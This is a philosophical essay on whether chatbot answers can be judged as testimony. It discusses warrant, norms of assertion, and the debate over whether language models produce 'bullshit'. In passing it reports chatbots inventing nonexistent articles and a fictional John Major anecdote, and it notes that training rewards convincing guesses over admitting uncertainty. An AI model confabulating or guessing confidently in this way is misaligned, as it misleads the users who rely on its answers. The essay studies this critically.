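# Whether language models' assertions can be judged as testimony under norms of warrant

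## Testimony, warrant and the rules for asserting

Testimony is what people offer when they tell one another things, as when a passer-by gives directions, a teacher explains where a species came from, or a newspaper prints a result. Most of what anyone knows about history, science or distant places came this way. Philosophers have long asked why it is reasonable to believe such reports, and what a speaker owes to the people who believe her. In recent years people have begun to put questions to language models, which are programs that continue text. Developers have trained most of the models in public use to answer questions in conversation. They answer in plain declarative sentences, and many readers take these answers much as they would take a colleague's word. People now dispute, in terms that long predate the models, whether the old standards for speakers apply to these answers.

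### Four answers to one question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the public library in a certain small town opened, and the true year is 1911. The chatbot might search the web, find the library's own history and reply "1911". It might have no information about the library and produce a year typical of small-town libraries, which happens to be 1911. It might find the county's register of public buildings, a usually reliable source in which a clerk mistyped the year as 1917, and reply "1917". Or it might have no information and reply "1908".

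A reply like these can go wrong by being false or by lacking warrant, and either failure can occur without the other. Warrant is the evidence, reliable method or other entitlement that makes a claim epistemically proper to believe or assert.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate grounds | "1911", from the library's own history: no failure | "1917", from a dependable register with a misprint: failure of truth only |
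| No adequate grounds | "1911", a guess that hits: failure of warrant only | "1908", a guess that misses: failure of both |

The two "1911" replies are identical, so a reader cannot tell them apart. An examiner who marks answers only as right or wrong cannot either, because such marks sort the replies by column, while warrant sorts them by row. The examiner would give the lucky guess full marks and the misprint none, even though the process behind "1917" is clearly the better one to consult about the next library.

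How much warrant a reply needs also depends on how much it claims. "Probably around 1910, but I have no record of this library" commits the source to less than a bare "1911" does, so it needs less warrant. A reply without warrant is not necessarily bullshit, which Harry Frankfurt defines as speech produced with indifference to its truth. A careful speaker who overrates her evidence can also assert something without warrant.

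Philosophers often use "warrant" more narrowly. Tyler Burge divides it into justification, which consists in reasons available to the believer, and entitlement, which a believer can have without being able to state any reason. A review of Burge's *Cognition through Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says this division prepares for most of the book's arguments, and contrasts it with theories on which young children and animals know nothing because they cannot produce reasons. Alvin Plantinga uses "warrant" for whatever turns true belief into knowledge, and philosophers disagree about whether a false belief could have it. Timothy Williamson reserves the word for the standing that the rule of assertion requires, which he takes to be knowledge. *Assertion and Its Many Norms* (2017) points out that, on his usage, an assertion may be unwarranted even if the speaker has excellent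 evidence for it. The "1917" cell would then be empty, since nobody knows a falsehood. The table needs the broad sense, in which grounds, reliability or entitlement can all supply warrant and a warranted claim can still be false.

### How a hearer comes to know

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007) defines an assertion as a speech act in which a speaker claims that something holds. J. L. Austin, who founded the theory of speech acts, distinguished what a speaker does in uttering words (asserting, asking, warning) from the effect on the hearer (convincing, alarming), so an assertion can be complete even if nobody believes it. *Assertion* also distinguishes the surface properties by which hearers recognise an assertion, such as the indicative mood, from the deep properties that make it one. Chatbot replies clearly have the surface properties, but philosophers disagree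 about the deep ones. Testimony is an assertion that a speaker offers, or a hearer takes, as a source of knowledge.

Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs independent reasons to believe testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, she must have positive reasons, which don't themselves rest on testimony, to think the report reliable. She must also have no undefeated defeater, meaning no unanswered information that the report is false or probably false. Believing testimony then reduces to perceiving that someone said something, remembering whether similar statements turned out to be true, and inferring that this one is probably true.

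Global reductionists want reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. Critics reply that nobody could collect such reasons, because checking Alice's word means asking Bill, checking Bill's means asking Carly, and the chain eventually loops or continues without end. Testimony is also too varied to have a single level of reliability. For example, friends are excellent sources on their own taste in music but often poor ones on politics.

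Local reductionists require less, only that the hearer have reasons to trust this speaker on this topic on this occasion. Even that may be too demanding. A three-year-old learns from her parents without having a track record to consult, and a traveller who asks a stranger the way to the hotel seems justified in following the directions. Some philosophers add that few hearers could meet the condition, because psychological evidence suggests that people are rather bad at spotting false reports, though that evidence is contested. The local requirement is at least clear for a chatbot user. She would need a record of this model's answers to this kind of question, and many correct answers about capital cities would give her little reason to trust its answers about small-town libraries.

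Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold instead that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what people tell her unless she has a defeater. Reid argued that human beings are naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe others, and to sense when a speaker is not to be trusted, so testimony is as basic a source of justification as perception. Opponents object that this permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees visitors from another planet drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which records that hungry tigers ate some of their friends. The finder has no evidence against the report, but he also has no idea whether these beings are truthful or whether their marks mean what the English words mean, so it seems irrational for him simply to believe it. The example is a problem for Reid's view because his argument concerned human beings and does not by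 itself extend to a source with a different make-up. On Lackey's own view, the hearer needs enough reasons to make trust not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable.

Defenders of the assurance view, such as Edward Hinchman and Richard Moran, think that both camps overlook the relation between speaker and hearer. A friend who tells you that the ice cream shop is open invites you to trust her and takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and this gives you at least part of your reason to believe her. On Hinchman's analysis, a speaker who tells a hearer something intends to give her a reason to believe it, intends her to recognise that intention, and intends the reason to come from that recognition. On this view the reason is not evidence. A fingerprint is evidence that someone was in the shop even if he left it by accident, but a speaker can only give an assurance intentionally.

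The layered intentions look too demanding for small children, who do not grasp such nested states of mind until five or six but learn from their parents long before that. Eavesdropping raises another problem. Suppose Evelyn overhears your friend, knows as much about her as you do, and believes the same thing about the shop. Your friend gave her word only to you, yet it is hard to see how your belief is better supported than Evelyn's. This seems a strong objection to the claim that assurance makes a belief better justified, but it is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that assurance gives the person addressed something extra, such as a right to complain if the shop is shut. A chatbot user may always be in Evelyn's position, able to learn from what the chatbot says although nobody has given the user their word.

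Philosophers also disagree about what a speaker must have to give a hearer knowledge. On the transmission view, a hearer can know something on a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it, just as a person can remember today only what she knew before. Many defenders add that if the speaker knows it, and the hearer believes it on her word with no undefeated defeater, the hearer comes to know it too.

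Lackey's best-known counterexample to the first claim is Stella, a creationist who teaches biology to a fourth-grade class. She has read the textbooks and appreciates how strong the evidence is, and she tells the class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Because of her faith she does not believe this, so she does not know it, since knowing involves believing. Her pupils take her word for it and seem to come to know it. If so, testimony can give hearers knowledge that the speaker lacks. Lackey explains this by arguing that people learn from a speaker's words rather than from her beliefs, and that the words can be reliable even when the beliefs are not.

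One could resist by tracing the knowledge back to the biologists who knew the fact and wrote the textbooks. Stella then passed it on without knowing it herself. This keeps the idea that knowledge must start with someone who knows, but gives up the claim that everyone who passes it on must know it too.

Lackey has another case with no earlier knower. An eye doctor wrongly tells Persia that her drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours. She ignores him, sees a badger in the car park, and later tells Fred about it. Her belief seems unjustified because she has no answer to the doctor's warning, but Fred never heard the warning and apparently learns about the badger from her. A defender of transmission can respond differently to this case. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, describes an argument by Maria Lasonen-Aarnio that people who ignore misleading counter-evidence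 have a bad habit but sometimes keep their knowledge. If she is right, Persia knew about the badger and passed that knowledge on.

The converse claim also has a counterexample. Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin told him, even an obvious lie. When Kevin truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him, but his willingness to believe anything Kevin says seems to keep him from knowing it. A user who accepts whatever a chatbot outputs is in much the same position, however good the chatbot's grounds are.

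Stella is the most relevant of these characters to language models. If hearers can learn only from speakers who know, we have to establish whether a chatbot knows anything before its answers can count as a source of testimonial knowledge. But if a speaker's words only need to be reliable, even a source with no beliefs could qualify, and people can measure reliability.

### What a speaker needs before asserting

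Work on norms of assertion concerns the speaker rather than the hearer. There are four recurring answers to the question of what epistemic standing she needs before she may assert something.

- Knowledge norm: assert something only if you know it.
- Truth norm: assert something only if it is true.
- Belief norm: assert something only if you believe it.
- Reasonable-belief norm: assert something only if it is reasonable for you to believe it, and partly for that reason.

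These rules limit what a speaker may assert but don't require anyone to assert anything, so staying silent breaks none of them. Williamson takes the rule of assertion to be constitutive, as the rules of chess are of chess. An utterance is an assertion partly because it is subject to the rule, though a speaker can break the rule and still have made an assertion.

If a human librarian gave the four replies instead of the chatbot, the truth norm would permit both "1911" replies, including the lucky one, although its defenders usually derive from it a further duty to have evidence. The reasonable-belief norm would permit the two replies in the top row, one of which is "1917". The belief norm would permit anything she sincerely believes. The knowledge norm is the strictest and would permit only the "1911" that has good grounds, and not always that. If the history she read contained two errors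 that happened to cancel out, she would have a true answer and good grounds but still not know. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier. Whether any of these rules can bind a program is a separate question, though Williamson includes "perhaps robots with AI" among the things that can know truths.

Williamson (1996) argued for the knowledge norm of assertion, and most later work responds to his case. Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, reduces that case to three arguments, the best known of which is the lottery argument.

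Suppose you have bought one ticket in an enormous lottery. The organisers have already drawn the winning number, which isn't yours, but they haven't published it yet. An acquaintance who knows only how many tickets there were tells you flatly, "Your ticket did not win." His statement is true, and adding more tickets to the lottery could make his evidence as strong as you like. Even so, he should not have said it, and you would be entitled to some resentment if you learned what he based it on.

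The truth norm has trouble explaining what was wrong with the assertion, because the assertion was true. A defender of the norm can say that a speaker should also have evidence of truth, but the acquaintance had plenty, and the worst he risked was giving you a false belief for a few minutes about something you might hardly care about. Williamson rejects the suggestion that the acquaintance misled you by hinting at inside information, because disowning the hint does not help. "Your ticket did not win, but I don't mean to imply that I have inside information" is as bad as before, while "Your ticket almost certainly did not win" is merely unkind. Williamson argues instead that assertion requires knowledge, which bare odds do not give.

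Williamson then extends the point to nearly any subject. In his example, you have no evidence about a claim *p*, but an expert knows whether it is true. She runs a lottery with a million tickets and gives each holder a slip. The winner's slip states whichever of *p* and not-*p* is true, and every loser's slip states the false one. Your slip reads "not-*p*". You have almost certainly lost, so not-*p* is almost certainly false, and the probability of *p* on your evidence is 999,999 in a million. But if that entitled you to assert *p*, you could also assert that your ticket lost, and in the original case it seemed that you may not. Williamson concludes that high probability alone never entitles a speaker to make an unqualified assertion.

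The next argument starts from a sentence that G. E. Moore found absurd: "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do." The sentence could be true, and a person could have good evidence for it, as the lottery player has for "My ticket lost, but I don't know that it did." Yet nobody can properly assert it. Under the knowledge norm, a speaker would have to know both halves to assert it properly. But if she knows that dogs bark, the second half is false, so she cannot know it. A rule that required only truth, or only good evidence, would sometimes permit the assertion.

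The remaining argument comes from the way people challenge assertions. "How do you know?" is a fair response to almost any assertion, and the speaker cannot avoid it by saying that she never claimed to know. "Do you know that?" is more aggressive, and "You don't know that!" dismisses the speaker outright. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* adds that someone who is asked whether the shop is open, and isn't in a position to say, normally replies "I don't know", although the question was about the shop and not about her. All this makes sense if people hear an assertion as a claim to the authority that knowledge gives.

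The evidence is good, though it doesn't single out knowledge as cleanly as Williamson would like. "It's raining, but I'm not certain that it is" sounds nearly as odd as Moore's sentence, and Jason Stanley has used such examples to argue for a norm of certainty. Lackey and Igor Douven accept that their weaker rules allow lottery assertions, and try to explain why these assertions still seem wrong. Mikkel Gerken proposes that a speaker must be able to give reasons for what she asserts, and that the context determines how good those reasons must be. Williamson objects that making assertion depend on that kind of ability overrates "smooth-talking confabulation", which he calls a professional skill of philosophers and which chatbots also have.

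Greenberg doubts that assertion has any special rule. He argues that to assert something sincerely is to act on one's belief in it, and that people in general should not act on epistemically faulty beliefs, which explains why the lottery assertion is wrong. Most of the debate then becomes one about which beliefs are faulty. Because Greenberg's argument starts from the speaker's belief, it does not apply to a speaker without beliefs.

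The main objection to the knowledge norm concerns people who assert something false on good evidence. In an example of Williamson's, a man looks out of the window in winter and says that there is snow outside, unaware that a film crew has covered the ground in white foam. The librarian who reads the misprinted register and answers "1917" is in the same position. Under the knowledge norm, both have broken the rule, but many philosophers find it implausible that either did anything wrong.

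Defenders reply that an assertion can break the norm even when the speaker is blameless. Williamson, arguing there for a parallel norm on belief, imagines a law that forbids commoners to touch the royal sceptre. A troublemaker throws the sceptre in a commoner's face, and the commoner has then broken the law but has an excellent excuse. Williamson distinguishes complying with a norm, being disposed to comply with it, and acting as someone with that disposition would act. Someone who acts in the third way usually has a good excuse even when the act breaks the norm. By this standard, "1917" is an excusable breach, but "1908" has no such excuse, because someone disposed to say only what she knows would not have said it.

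According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that the excuse reply adds senses in which an assertion can be proper, or that it is too general. Schechter's *No Need for Excuses* rejects both the appeal to excuses and the norm it is used to defend. John Turri, by contrast, uses experiments on how people judge false assertions to argue that a proper assertion must be true, so speakers' intuitions don't all support the critics.

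Stella is a harder case for the knowledge norm than the man at the window. Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, argues that some speakers assert what they do not know "without being subject to criticism in any relevant sense", and teachers like Stella are her leading examples. Stella is aware that she does not believe what she tells the class, so she cannot offer the excuse that she reasonably thought she knew it, and she doesn't seem to need an excuse. A defender of the norm might say that her duty as a teacher overrides it, as urgency does when someone shouts "That's your train!" knowing only that it probably is. But Stella does not seem to sacrifice one standard to another, because she tells her pupils what the evidence supports, which is what they needed from her.

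Anyone who only wants to judge a chatbot's grounds doesn't need to choose between the knowledge norm and the reasonable-belief norm. They give different verdicts on "1917", but both rule out "1908" and the lucky "1911". The reasonable-belief norm is more convenient because it distinguishes "1917" from "1908" directly, whereas someone using the knowledge norm must appeal to excuses to explain why "1917" is better.

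### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They then fine-tune it on sample conversations and on ratings of its replies by people or other programs, which affects its tone and how readily it declines to answer. To write a reply, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Many systems can also run a search or take in documents, and the retrieved passages are added to the text that the model continues. So the grounds for "1911", if it has any, may lie in regularities that the model picked up in training or in a page that it just retrieved, but the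 sentence can look exactly the same without any grounds. The probabilities attach to the next token and not to the truth of the claim, so they don't show that every chatbot answer is a lottery assertion. Williamson also distinguishes a chancy cause from chancy evidence. Human eyesight is subject to random error too, but a person who sees that it is raining does not say so on the basis of probabilities.

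## The view that models produce bullshit

Some philosophers hold that chatbots produce statements without any concern for whether they are true, which makes their output bullshit in the technical sense of Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*. This complaint is about chatbots in general and doesn't depend on the grounds for any particular answer. It is easy to confuse with the charge that an answer lacks warrant, since both may apply to the same error, such as an invented date.

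### Frankfurt on the speaker, Cohen on the text

Frankfurt's essay appeared in 1986 and became a short book in 2005. One of its first examples is an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein, which *Is ChatGPT Full of Bullshit?* (Gorrieri 2024) also uses to introduce the idea. When Wittgenstein called his acquaintance Fania Pascal, who had just had her tonsils out, she croaked that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He was disgusted, and told her that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt takes this odd reaction seriously for the sake of argument. On his reading, Wittgenstein was offended that Pascal was "not even trying" to get things right. She wasn't lying, because she had no view about the feelings of injured dogs that she could have been hiding.

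Lying takes more care than bullshitting, because a liar wants a particular falsehood to replace a particular truth in someone's beliefs and so has to keep track of what she takes the truth to be. *Epistemically exploitative bullshit* points out that she mainly deceives her hearer about the fact in question and only indirectly about what she is doing. A bullshitter need not deceive anyone about any fact, but he hides that he doesn't much care whether his statements are true. In another of Frankfurt's examples, a Fourth of July orator talks bombastically about the greatness of his country. He wants the audience to think of him as a patriot, not to change their beliefs about American history, and every sentence of his speech could be true. Frankfurt calls bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are" because the liar responds to the truth while the bullshitter ignores it.

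Frankfurt's account has a negative condition, that the speaker lacks concern for truth, and a positive one, that he "misrepresents what he is up to". Frankfurt describes the positive condition as the bullshitter's only indispensable mark, but Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at Glasgow, point out in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that some of Frankfurt's own examples don't seem to meet it. Pascal was hardly trying to deceive Wittgenstein about how much she knew about dogs. Frankfurt also counts advertising among the clearest cases of bullshit, although everyone expects advertisers to say misleading things.

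Critics also dispute the negative condition. A student who cannot answer an exam question may fill the page with statements she has checked carefully, because she would lose marks for errors, but she still seems to be bullshitting her examiner. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, notes that philosophers have offered counterexamples to every part of Frankfurt's account, and that some doubt that any single definition of bullshit is adequate.

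G. A. Cohen looked for bullshit in the text rather than in the speaker's state of mind. For him, bullshit is text so unclear that nobody could clarify it, and he associated it with French Marxists. An author who cares a great deal about truth can write such text without noticing. In *Further into Bullshit*, Cohen recalls that he first drafted a set of counterexamples to Frankfurt, then realised that the two of them were "interested in different bullshits", his own from academic work and Frankfurt's from ordinary life. The chatbot's "1908", given as the year a small-town library opened, is clear, so it is not bullshit in Cohen's sense, though it may well be in Frankfurt's.

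### The argument about ChatGPT

Hicks and colleagues argue against the habit of calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations". Their argument can be set out in ten steps.

1. To lie is to state something one believes to be false, with the intention that the hearer believe it.
2. To hallucinate is to have an abnormal perceptual experience. ChatGPT perceives nothing, and it produces its false sentences by the same process as its true ones.
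3. Both lying and hallucinating presuppose some concern with how things are. ChatGPT's makers did not design it to represent how things are, so neither word fits.
4. A speaker bullshits if she is indifferent to whether what she utters is true. This is hard bullshit if she also intends to mislead her audience about her agenda, and soft bullshit if she does not.
5. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it has none.
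6. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
7. If it has some, its design indicates what they are. Its makers designed it to produce convincing, human-like text, so it does not intend to convey truths in this case either.
8. Something that produces sentences which look capable of being true or false, without intending to convey truths, is indifferent to truth.
9. So ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit.
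10. If a function that a system acquires through design can count as an intention, ChatGPT intends to pass for an ordinary conversational partner with beliefs and aims. That would mislead its audience about its agenda, and its output would be hard bullshit.

Step 8 refers to sentences to exclude objects such as rocks, which don't intend to convey truths either but wouldn't be called bullshitters. Hicks and colleagues also distinguish ChatGPT from a pen or a dictionary, which people can use to produce bullshit but which produces no text of its own.

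"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues confidently that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit and more tentatively that it produces hard bullshit. It gives several arguments for the second claim. One appeals to the program's function. Developers honed ChatGPT in a process that resembles artificial selection, and some philosophers of mind explain human and animal intentions in terms of selected functions. Another uses Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The paper suggests that someone who takes this stance towards ChatGPT will predict its behaviour badly if she assumes it wants to convey truths, and better if she assumes it wants to seem like a person.

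The intention could also belong to a human. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay wants the marker to believe that an attentive person wrote it, and doesn't care whether it is accurate. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu argued in 2023, before Hicks and colleagues, that chatbots bullshit because their designers meant them to sound convincing. Gorrieri also appeals to the manufacturer. She revises the definition so that a bullshitter disregards truth, does not say so, and has an ulterior motive, which in ChatGPT's case is OpenAI's aim of keeping users in the chat.

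These arguments that models produce hard bullshit seem weak. A user who knows she is typing to a program is not deceived into thinking it is a person. A defender would do better to argue that the program passes itself off as informative, but whether that is a pretence depends on what its makers built it to do. Whether a model meets Gorrieri's requirement of concealment also depends on the product. She says ChatGPT presents every answer with confidence, but that was never true of all its answers, and a developer can change how it presents them.

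Part of the case for the word "bullshit" is practical. People who believe that a chatbot hallucinates will try to correct its inputs, for instance by connecting it to a database, and Hicks and colleagues reported that this had worked poorly with the chatbots of the time. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, replies that the rhetoric of bullshit does harm in education by undermining strategies for reducing the tools' risks. Flenady and Sparrow (2025), in *Cut the Bullshit*, also write about universities, but they side with Frankfurt and deny that chatbots can be tutors or collaborators. A label could be useful in classrooms and still be inaccurate, so this dispute doesn't settle whether the ten steps are sound.

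### Indifference without attitudes

Wyatt's talk *Output first* details the objections that David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) raise against Hicks and colleagues. According to Wyatt, they point out that when we call a person indifferent to the truth, we normally assume that she could have cared about it. A person who produces soft bullshit can still care about the truth, but it is highly contentious whether a model can. The comparison with human bullshitters therefore treats the model as more like a person than the evidence allows. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, also appeals to Frankfurt, and thinks that recent authors have concluded too quickly that models are bullshitting.

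Hicks and colleagues can answer anyone who insists on Frankfurt's positive condition, since they introduced soft bullshit precisely to do without it. Soft bullshit requires only the negative condition, which they think the mere absence of an attitude satisfies. Fisher grants them this reading for the sake of argument and finds a further difficulty. The definition concerns what a speaker utters, and on standard views, saying something requires the right kind of intentions. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach may happen to spell "hi", but neither has said anything. If ChatGPT has no intentions, as step 6 supposes, it may not be a speaker, in which case it has no utterances to be indifferent about.

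The purely negative reading also covers too much. A smoke alarm with a recorded voice that announces "There is smoke in the hall" has no attitudes, yet it produces a sentence that is true or false. By steps 6 and 8, its announcement is soft bullshit even when it is true. A defender would surely answer that engineers built the alarm to speak only when it detects smoke. That is a good answer, but a defender who gives it concedes that the absence of attitudes does not establish indifference by itself. Indifference also depends on what the designers made the device respond to. The argument then rests on the claim about design in step 7, whether or not ChatGPT has intentions.

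Defenders can accept this and restate the charge without mental states. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that a process has the functional profile of bullshit if it generates assertions and is trained with rewards for sounding convincing, regardless of accuracy. It calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter". Fisher instead asks whether a system has any procedure for checking its output. She defines mindless bullshitting as answering a request for facts with a claim that the system has not first assessed as true or false. Her definition avoids the word "speaker" and excludes requests for fiction, because a user who asks for a story doesn't want reliable information.

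Both restatements seem to withstand the objection about attitudes. They also make the charge easier to refute in particular cases, because trainers can change what they reward and engineers can add a check. Neither restatement supports a verdict as general as step 6, which was meant to apply to any chatbot without intentions, however its developers had built it.

### Training for correct answers

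Step 7 describes a program whose makers wanted it to produce convincing text. Gunkel and Coghlan object that developers fine-tune some models for correctness. These models appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it.

Hicks and colleagues can explain why models are often accurate. People are right more often than chance would make them, so a program that imitates their writing will often be right too. Good human bullshit also contains some truth, which is part of what makes it convincing. This explanation is fair for a model that has only learned to predict text, but much less persuasive for one whose trainers compared its answers with known correct ones and strengthened whatever produced a match, because those trainers selected for correctness itself.

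Routledge thinks that Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan all failed to fully answer the argument that models produce bullshit on its own terms. He claims that the argument has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. He uses two theories of function to distinguish ways a model might have a function. On the first, which Larry Wright proposed in 1973, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump. By this standard, producing truths is a function of a model tuned on correct answers, but only a side effect of a pure text predictor, like the heart's thumping.

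The second theory, by Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, ties an artefact's function to the plans for its use that designers develop and pass on to users. If a company offers a chatbot as a way to look things up, informing people is plausibly one of the chatbot's functions even when it does this badly, just as a clock that runs slow still has the function of telling the time.

Hicks and colleagues can't easily dismiss functions, because step 10 relies on one. If selection for human-like conversation can give a program something like an intention to pass for a person, then selection for correct answers can presumably give it something like an intention to be correct. They could reply that having a function is never enough to make a thing care, since the smoke alarm has one and doesn't care about smoke. But then ChatGPT's function isn't enough to give it an intention to deceive either, and the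 case for hard bullshit has to rest on its users and designers.

A better reply starts from what the trainers reward. A human rater who reads a confident paragraph about a small-town library usually can't tell whether the date is right, and may prefer the paragraph that sounds better. This kind of training fits the description in *The Polite Liar* quite closely. Even a reward for correct answers doesn't distinguish an answer with grounds from a lucky one. Wyatt quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying that standard training and evaluation "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". Rewarding correct answers gives a program a function related to truth, but doesn't give it one related to warrant.

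So the objection succeeds against the claim that every language model is indifferent to truth by design. A particular model may still be indifferent to truth on a particular kind of question. Measurement can partly settle whether it is, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes a Bullshit Index for that purpose.

### True and well-sourced answers

On the account in steps 4 to 9, a chatbot produces bullshit all the time. Hicks and colleagues accept this, and write that a chatbot's inaccuracies show it to be bullshitting "even when it's right". Gunkel and Coghlan think a good account should be more selective, and Wyatt illustrates why with two cases. In one, he asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on deflationary theories of truth, and none of the articles it lists exists. In the other, he asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to referee a draft as a hard-headed reviewer, and its report identifies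 real flaws that he had missed. Most people would call the list bullshit, but few would say that of the report.

A defender can reply that Frankfurt never required bullshit to be false. A student who bluffs her way to a correct answer has still bluffed. Fisher distinguishes the activity of bullshitting from the product, and observes that the activity may not always yield bullshit and that bullshit may not always come from the activity. The defender could therefore grant that Claude's report was useful and still criticise how Claude produced it.

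That reply is reasonable for answers that are right by luck, but it is harder to defend for well-sourced answers. Suppose a chatbot looks up the library's history, finds "1911" and repeats it. Hicks and colleagues would say that the program writes its search query and its answer by the same word-by-word process as any other text, and uses the source only to be more convincing. But that process can make an answer depend on a source. If the history had said "1913", the chatbot would have replied "1913". It is hard to see what more a mindless system would have to do before we stopped calling it indifferent to the truth.

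In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. She knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992, with press photographers and a good-natured smile. A month later, the same question produced a reply that there was no record of the event. The change may not have been stable, since other users could still obtain false accounts, but she uses it to illustrate what a check would achieve. A system might compare its draft with reference texts before releasing it, pass a calculation to separate software such as Wolfram|Alpha, or retrieve a passage and report what it contains. She argues that a system that does any of these has stopped bullshitting, even if the source turns out to be wrong.

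Her proposal is vague about what counts as assessing content for truth. One method she mentions uses other language models to check whether the first model's claims appear in reference texts. If word-by-word prediction cannot assess truth, as she says of unconstrained generation, someone could ask why a second predictor can. The natural answer is that the checker's verdict depends on the reference text. That seems right to me in principle, though it makes the difference between checking and generating a matter of degree.

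Wyatt takes Gunkel and Coghlan's advice and judges the output itself. He starts from Florian Cova's view that bullshit looks like an interesting contribution to an inquiry but proves much less interesting when a minimally competent person inspects it. In Cova's example, a waiter in Nice tells a visitor that a dish is "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", and the visitor gets sardines in oil. The name tracks the contents of the dish, because an experienced diner could work out what it means, yet it is natural to call it bullshit. Wyatt simplifies Cova's view into the rule that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. On this view, anything running a process that produces bullshit more often than not is bullshitting, whether or not it has a mind.

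This gives the intended verdicts on the invented articles and the referee's report, but less attractive ones on the four replies about the library. The table assumes that the user only wants to learn the right year, and that the chatbot retrieved its answer in the two cases where it had grounds.

| Reply | True? | Adequate grounds? | Hicks and colleagues | Fisher | Wyatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
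| "1911", from the library's history | Yes | Yes | Bullshit | Not bullshit | Not bullshit |
| "1911", a lucky guess | Yes | No | Bullshit | Bullshit | Not bullshit |
| "1917", from a misprinted register | No | Yes | Bullshit | Not bullshit | Bullshit |
| "1908", an unlucky guess | No | No | Bullshit | Bullshit | Bullshit |

If the user wants only the right year, Wyatt's rule excuses a lucky guess and condemns a careful answer that repeats a misprint from a dependable register. Wyatt does say that an assertion is more likely to be bullshit if it is insufficiently grounded in the evidence, and he could reply that the user wants knowledge, not just the right year. The lucky guess would then count as bullshit too, but the careful answer still would, since nobody gains knowledge from a false date. Wyatt allows that a more sophisticated account of the process might meet the demand for selectivity,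 and Fisher's seems to do so.

### Bullshit and warrant

Fisher's verdicts match the column for adequate grounds, but only because the sources in these examples are dependable. She says that a system can stop bullshitting without using good sources, just as a person who states a belief they hold on poor evidence is not a bullshitter. A chatbot that copied the library's date from a joke website would have taken some account of truth, but its answer would still lack warrant.

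A bullshitter can also have excellent evidence. Suppose a librarian read the library's history this morning and still has it open on her desk. A visitor asks when the library opened. She wants to impress him with a quick answer, doesn't care whether it is right, and says the first year that comes into her head, 1911. Her claim is true and her evidence supports it, but the evidence had nothing to do with why she said it. She violates Lackey's reasonable-belief norm, which requires a speaker to assert something partly because it is reasonable to believe. She might satisfy the knowledge norm if she still knows the date from her reading, although Williamson could criticise her for not being disposed to say only what she knows.

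The visitor is not in a good position either, since she would have given him a wrong year just as readily. Other indifferent speakers are more dependable. A press officer may care only about how he comes across, but read out statements that a careful colleague has checked. If Lackey is right that hearers learn from a speaker's words and not from her beliefs, the press officer's audience can learn from him as Stella's pupils learned from her. Training or retrieval might likewise make a chatbot's answers dependable. A model's indifference to truth would therefore not be enough to show that its answers lack warrant.

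Some philosophers would reject this separation. Fisher mentions a family of rival definitions on which bullshitting is speaking without adequate evidence, so that every bullshitter's claim lacks warrant. But those definitions also make an honest speaker who overrates her evidence a bullshitter. In Frankfurt's sense, bullshit involves indifference to truth, which is a fault in how someone produces a claim and can't be identified from the claim or the evidence for it. An examiner who discovers that nothing supported "1908" has found that the answer lacked warrant. To call it bullshit as well, she would have to find out what the system was responding to when it produced the date.

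## The view that models cannot assert or testify

Some philosophers think that chatbots do not break the norms of assertion when they give bad answers, just as a cat that pushes a pawn sideways does not break the rules of chess, because it is not playing. A user may find the answer "1908" useless, and an engineer may count it as an error, but on this view there was no speaker who claimed more than she had grounds for. The view would also undercut the charge that chatbots bullshit, as Fisher saw when she asked whether a system without intentions utters anything.

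### Understanding, attitudes and other minds

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, collect the main objections to chatbot assertion but think most of them prove less than they seem to. One objection is that a speaker has to understand her words, and a model that has processed only text may learn how "red" and "feathery" combine with other words without grasping what they refer to. Williams and Bayne reply that blind people partly grasp "red" through its connections with other concepts, and that understanding "infinity" or "gene" depends little on the senses. Most leading systems now also process images and sound. The objection therefore shows at most that models understand many words incompletely, which is also true of a patient who repeats her diagnosis to her family.

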